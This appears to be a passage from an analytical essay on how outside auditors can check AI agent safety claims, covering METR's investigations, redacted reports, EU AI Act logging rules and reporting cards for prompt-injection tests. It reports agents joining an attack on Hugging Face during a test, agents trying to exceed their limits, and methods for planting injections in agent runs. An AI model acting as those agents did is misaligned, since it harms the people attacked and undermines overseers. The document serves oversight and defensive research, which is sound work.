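The transcript of a successful injection also gives attackers a working example. It may remain useful to them after the developer fixes the problem, because attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives possible misuse and commercial sensitivity as the company's reasons for sharing some information with chosen evaluators instead of the public.

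This is a good reason not to publish successful attacks in full, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an auditor. A company can also publish the tool calls and remove the hostile text. Readers could then check whether the agent sent out the customer list, although they couldn't judge whether the attack was a fair test.

Sharing traces with auditors also has some risk, since attackers could steal any additional copy. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

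Published transcripts could also spoil future tests. Developers often train models on text from the web, so a later model might learn to resist the published attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. Writing forty realistic scenarios can take months, which gives evaluators a reason to keep the transcripts private.

A developer that ran a test already has all the transcripts, so showing them to an auditor gives the developer nothing new to train on. The risk is mainly that other developers will get the transcripts and train on them. Evaluators can limit this risk by publishing only a random sample, or by waiting to publish until they retire the test.

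### Too many records, or the wrong ones

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a security test. METR received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts for its investigation. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic's search for similar incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far more than any auditor could read.

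An auditor who only wants to check the scoring can read a random sample of runs instead of all of them. If the evaluators scored 1% of all runs wrongly, a sample of 300 would very probably contain at least one error.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare, serious incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven known runs, so an auditor would have to draw about a third of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs. Auditors instead need to search the whole collection with software, read what it finds, and estimate what it misses.

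Random sampling also works only if the auditor draws the sample. A company that chooses the records could supply a thousand genuine transcripts and leave out the ten that contradict its safety claim. The audit might then be worse than none, because the company could advertise an outside endorsement of a false claim.

METR's work at OpenAI shows how much an audit can depend on the choice of records, even when the company cooperates. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine. When their first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back to clarify. After their second report noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set of transcripts, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. An auditor who had asked fewer questions would have had to work with the first set of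 data.

Selection is easier to prevent in planned tests than in incidents. Evaluators can tell an auditor in advance how many runs they will carry out, and provide a hash of each transcript before the auditor picks any. The company then can't quietly drop a run that went badly. In an incident, nobody knows which records are relevant until someone has searched for them. Anthropic's first review accidentally missed a whole set of transcripts, so an auditor can't assume that even an honest company has supplied everything.

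### How much access outsiders have had

METR thinks investigators of serious incidents need complete transcripts, or environments in which they can reconstruct the incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also thinks they should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

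Actual access has varied widely:

| Case in 2026 | What outsiders could examine | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident | One transcript | The same transcript |
| METR at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days on site | A report with at most 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews, over eleven weeks | Conclusions without most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

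The published Mythos 5 transcript gives the public the most direct evidence of the three, but it covers only one run. METR's later access to Anthropic's incident transcripts is much wider, but it is confidential.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could read the models' unredacted reasoning. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for experiments and analysis, but METR took no payment.

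OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The investigation covered what the agents did in much more detail than what caused their behaviour. It did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies. METR had wanted independent researchers to examine how training produces misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies address the causes, but those questions were largely left to OpenAI.

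The Anthropic assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, so its evidence was largely internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The case shows how redaction can affect a published assessment, but little about access to agents' traces.

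According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

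Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they can't fill them. This matters especially because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

METR spent far longer at Anthropic than at OpenAI, yet outsiders can check less of the resulting report. Long access helps the evaluator, but the public benefits only if the evaluator can publish the evidence. The reports' subjects probably explain part of the difference, since a company's research speed is closer to its trade secrets than the behaviour of agents in a failed test is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

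Under METR's terms with Anthropic, Anthropic may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that information was redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can therefore withhold non-public evidence for a conclusion it dislikes but can't stop METR from publishing that conclusion.

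According to the same article, Anthropic expanded METR's access in October. Six METR staff began to receive company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This should make METR's conclusions better informed, but it doesn't by itself make them easier for anyone else to check.

A British House of Commons committee has tested how far the argument from trade secrets extends. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the complete METR safety report or a reason for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

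Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the information but did not rule out sharing it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

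Byrne's distinction seems right. Sharing the report with a committee that keeps it confidential doesn't help Anthropic's competitors unless someone leaks it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it had already accepted some of that risk with METR. White didn't explain in the letter why the committee would be less safe than METR.

### Doubts about METR's independence

When a company withholds the evidence, the public has to rely on the evaluator. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic for the public to rely on it. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

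Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The objection about money is more complicated. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges points out that this is what the companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the people involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

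Finally, Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR says that donations fund most of its work and that it can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably afford to pay to use the models. But it would still need a company's consent to access that company's internal models and records.

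METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

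These reviews are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, but weaker evidence that it never softens a criticism, because readers can't see what it left out. In a footnote to its OpenAI report, METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. This candid admission supports the concern about access that a company can withdraw.

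Doubts about METR are therefore another reason to give more than one outside group access to the evidence. If a regulator or a group of critics with different funders could examine the same transcripts, readers wouldn't have to decide how independent METR is. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. These organisations would check METR's conclusions only if they examined the same questions with the same evidence.

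### What the law requires

Outsiders have needed the companies' consent to see most of this evidence. Anthropic reports that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not specify which records the evaluators may read or what they may publish.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under other articles, companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers must show the logs to authorities that make a reasoned request. Suppliers must also keep technical documentation that includes test logs and signed, dated test reports.

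Companies don't have to comply with these duties yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

An office assistant that only answers customers' mail would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications generally would. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly describes what the logs are for and leaves the exact fields open. A company might think it had complied by recording only the time and name of each tool call, but an auditor couldn't use that log to check whether the agent had followed a rule about approvals.

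A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the one inside the office assistant. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

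Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This access mainly lets the Commission run new tests. It can also demand information it needs to assess whether a provider has complied with the Act. That could presumably include transcripts of the provider's own tests, although the Act doesn't mention them.

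The Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets they see, so confidentiality is not a reason to refuse them access. But only authorities and the experts they appoint have these powers. A company that wants to read the test runs behind the office assistant's 99% would still have to negotiate access with the maker, preferably before signing the contract.

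## Reporting a threat model together with its evidence

A buyer who can read the office assistant's test runs still needs a report explaining what the maker tested and what the results mean. Several groups have published lists of what such a report should contain. Some lists cover the records an agent keeps and others cover how evaluators tested it, so a company making a safety claim needs items from both kinds.

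### The Auditability Card

In April 2026, Nian and colleagues proposed the Auditability Card, a set of six questions for anyone who publishes an agent. Five match their five conditions for an audit, and the sixth is about missing logs. They filled in part of a card for Aegis, their group's program for checking tool calls. The answers for the office assistant are invented.

| Question | Answer for Aegis | Invented answer for the office assistant |
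|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Each tool call's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision | Every mailbox search, record lookup and outgoing email, with the full text |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Blocked and repeated calls, but not work handed to the separate email agent |
| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable rules, with the decision stored beside each call | An email with a customer's record attached may go only to that customer |
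| How far back can the record trace responsibility? | To the component that made the call, and partly beyond it | To the employee who started the task |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | A hash chain, with the only copy at the company |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The auditor has to rely on the mail server's log |

An auditor can learn from these short answers that the office assistant's record has a gap wherever the email agent takes over, and that the company could rebuild the hash chain because nobody else has a copy. The third answer for Aegis is less useful because it doesn't name any rules.

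Nian and colleagues also tested a fallback for when logs are missing: hiding a statistical signal in the words each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor could use the signal to attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, this fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The method also can't restore a missing approval.

### What other checklists add

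The card has no field for the attacker, the number of attacks or the definition of success. Even if a company answered all six questions perfectly, the buyer would learn only that someone could investigate a leak, not how likely a leak is.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has a list closer to a threat model. It recommends that security claims include task performance as well as attack results, the model and harness versions, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies adaptive attackers and false alarms as common omissions.

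A report needs a separate description of the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Harness Card that covers step limits, tools, memory, retries, logging, output checks and permissions, including the points where a person must approve an action. In its tests of three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. These scores measure programming ability, but the relabelling attacks on coding agents showed that the harness matters for security too.

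An agent's configuration can also change during a test, for example if the office assistant installs a new skill. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* therefore proposes recording what the developer released, which parts can change, the starting configuration, any important changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. The paper found no existing requirement to keep such a record.

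*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) explains why a report should state how many attempts the agent itself had. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of finishing its task and a 1% chance of exceeding its limits, and that either event ends the run. Its chance of exceeding its limits is about 9% within ten attempts and 50% with unlimited attempts.

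Bouke also separates an agent's attempts to exceed its limits from the environment's failure to stop them. One agent might attempt this in 1% of runs with nothing to stop it, while another attempts it in 20% of runs and a sandbox blocks 95% of its attempts. Both succeed in 1% of runs, but the second would be far more dangerous in a weaker sandbox.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) has fields for tests that the developer ran but didn't report, and for differences between the tested and released versions. Without these fields, a company could run five tests and publish only the best result.

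Official guidance is less specific about attacks on agents. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out adversarial testing and refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems of testing agents.

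Some developers already publish much of this information. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, planted injections in 85 recorded agent runs. Each injection had to be somewhere that any malicious person could reasonably write, and it succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's assigned goal. The report also warns that comparisons between models need caution because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. Beam might look safer than Claude simply because Shade was trained less against Beam.

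### Who has the information

Filling in every field may take more than one company. The model's developer knows which version of the model is running, the harness provider knows how retries work, and the company using the assistant knows which customer records it can open.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, divides responsibility for security along similar lines. Developers should anticipate how others will use their models, assess the general risks, help others add safeguards and keep working on defences against injection. Deployers, the companies that offer agents to users, can isolate agents, limit their permissions, monitor them, check their inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs "where appropriate".

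The brief defines harness providers but gives them no specific duties. It calls the harness a natural place for logging, since the agent's actions pass through it, but mentions auditable records of inputs, reasons and approvals only as part of a "possible future state".

The brief offers security guidance and isn't meant as a reporting standard. It lets a company decide whether logs are appropriate, so a company could follow it, keep no logs, and be unable to answer most of the Auditability Card's questions.

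### A completed example

The table combines published fields into one report on a fictional test of the office assistant. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Invented entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Protect customer records from a stranger who can email the employee, knows the tools and defences, and sees only replies | *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* |
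| System and version | Harness 4.2 with the model released on 1 October; customers now use harness 4.3 | *Evaluation Cards* |
| Permissions in force | Read the mailbox, look up any record and email any address; a filter scans outgoing mail for customer data | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Attacker's budget | 40 tasks with ten attempts each, and a chance to revise the email after each attempt | *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* |
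| Definition of success | Any field from a customer's record reaches an address that isn't that customer's | Shaw |
| Runs | 400 started; 12 excluded because the software crashed before the assistant read the hostile email; 388 scored | Shaw |
| Attack results | No successes; the filter blocked an attempt to send a record in nine runs | Bouke |
| Ordinary work | 34 of 40 tasks completed with no attack present | *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* |
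| Traces | All 400 at an outside testing firm, signed and hash-chained | Nian and colleagues |
| Redactions | The public copy omits the text of the hostile emails | *Evaluation Cards* |
| Limits of the claim | Does not cover harness 4.3, hostile tools, stored memory or false summaries | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Together, the fields show that the attacker never succeeded, but that in nine runs the model tried to send a record and only the filter prevented it. If harness 4.3 has a different filter, the number of successful attacks may no longer be zero.

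The 12 excluded attacks also matter, because counting them all as successes would raise the success rate from zero to 3%. An auditor can determine whether they would have worked by reading their traces, but only because the testing firm kept them.

The attacker made ten related attempts on each of 40 tasks, so the attacks weren't independent. The uncertainty is therefore larger than it would be for 388 independent attacks, where zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

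### Claims an auditor can check

From this test, the maker could claim that the assistant sent no customer data to outside addresses in the 388 scored runs, under the stated attacker. An auditor could check the claim as follows:

1. Verify the signatures and hashes, and confirm that there are 400 traces.
2. Read the 12 excluded traces to see whether the software really crashed before the assistant read the hostile email.
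3. Confirm that the hostile email reached the model in the other 388.
4. Compare the recipient and contents of every outgoing email with the customer records.
5. Compare the number of emails in the traces with the test mail server's log.

One customer's record in an email to a stranger would prove the claim false.

An auditor can't check the claim "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" because it doesn't specify the attacker or define a successful attack. If the auditor made the assistant write a false summary, the maker could reply that false summaries don't count. If the auditor's attacks all failed, a better attacker might still succeed.

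The problem is vagueness, not breadth, since an auditor can check even a claim about every possible email if the software enforces it.

A precise claim can also be nearly useless. If the attacker had sent the same clumsy email 400 times, the maker could truthfully report zero successes and the auditor could confirm it. The buyer still has to judge whether the attacker in the report resembles the ones the company will face.

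### What agent developers disclose

Most developers publish far less than this example contains. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information available by 31 December 2025 about 30 widely used agents. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, which made 240 entries in total, and found nothing for 135 of them.

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, while nine had published results on ability benchmarks. They call this selective disclosure a weaker form of "safety-washing".

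Enterprise agents, the category closest to the office assistant, lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. An outside firm had tested the security of one of them, HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results.

The index measures what companies published, and some companies may have run tests privately. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. They also found that ten agents provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning. These traces help users supervise an agent, but there may be no protected copy for an auditor.

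Published evaluations also have gaps. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety from January 2025 to September 2026. In 79, the evaluators counted an agent that ran out of attempts as a failure, so readers couldn't tell the two outcomes apart. None of the evaluators reported everything needed to estimate how risk builds up over repeated attempts. This standard is demanding because Bouke derived it from a new statistical model that most of them couldn't have known about.

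### The 617 security findings

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects as evidence that agents are poorly prepared for audits. The scan covered OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct, and produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

The findings come from Agent Audit, a program built by some of the same researchers. It searches an agent's code and settings for risky patterns without running the agent. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *Agent Audit* that the program found 40 of 42 known flaws in their own benchmark, with six false alarms.

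Agent Audit's accuracy on whole projects seems to be much lower. When Nian and colleagues scanned the agent platform OpenClaw with a later version, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false alarms. Most concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that manual checks confirmed none of Agent Audit's findings in the project Langflow and three in Aider, where many others were false alarms.

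These results don't show how many of the 617 findings are false, because the projects and versions differ. But only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence tier, so the total is probably a poor estimate of the number of real flaws.

Even if every finding were real, the scan would provide little direct evidence about auditability, because the security of a project's tools doesn't determine whether it keeps a complete, signed record of every call. Nian and colleagues accept that the findings are only a proxy, but argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, especially if an attacker could use an unsafe tool to alter the logs. A direct test would run each agent and count how many of the card's questions could be answered from its records.

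### Whether cards become paperwork

One objection to these cards is that companies will fill them in without becoming any safer. A maker could answer the question about rules with "configurable policies" and the question about phases with "full lifecycle coverage", and a buyer would learn almost nothing. Filling in the cards might also take time away from fixing the harness.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) checked 24 systems that carry out scientific research against a reporting checklist. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but random seeds or execution traces for only 38%. Outsiders need the traces to find out what happened in a particular run. The survey recommends using its checklist as "an evidence standard, not a label set", with a minimum level of evidence for each item.

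Honest and complete answers can also mislead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop developers from choosing a harness that favours their model. For example, a company could test the office assistant in its safest configuration and describe that configuration fully and accurately, but sell the assistant in a different configuration.

Software can prevent some empty answers. Shaw's test harness won't start if there is nowhere to insert the hostile text, or if the definition of success names a tool that doesn't exist. It automatically records the model, defence, software versions and a hash of the test set. It also saves the definition of success with each trace, so someone else can rescore the runs without access to the model. Nian and colleagues also want agent frameworks to fill in part of the Auditability Card from their actual settings, which would save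 work and leave less room for flattering descriptions.

Reporting standards can also require less detail when that is enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, separates minimal requirements from full compliance. Developers state whether the model had tools or a harness to meet the minimum, and also state resource limits, such as the maximum number of tokens, for full compliance. A small company could start with a similar minimum for its agents.

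The objection is therefore strong against cards that contain only descriptions, and much weaker against cards whose answers point to evidence. If the office assistant's card states that the record includes every outgoing email, the buyer can ask for one day's trace and compare it with the mail server's log. Even a card that nobody checks at first has some value, because after a leak the buyer can show which statement was false, which is much harder with a promise that the assistant is secure.
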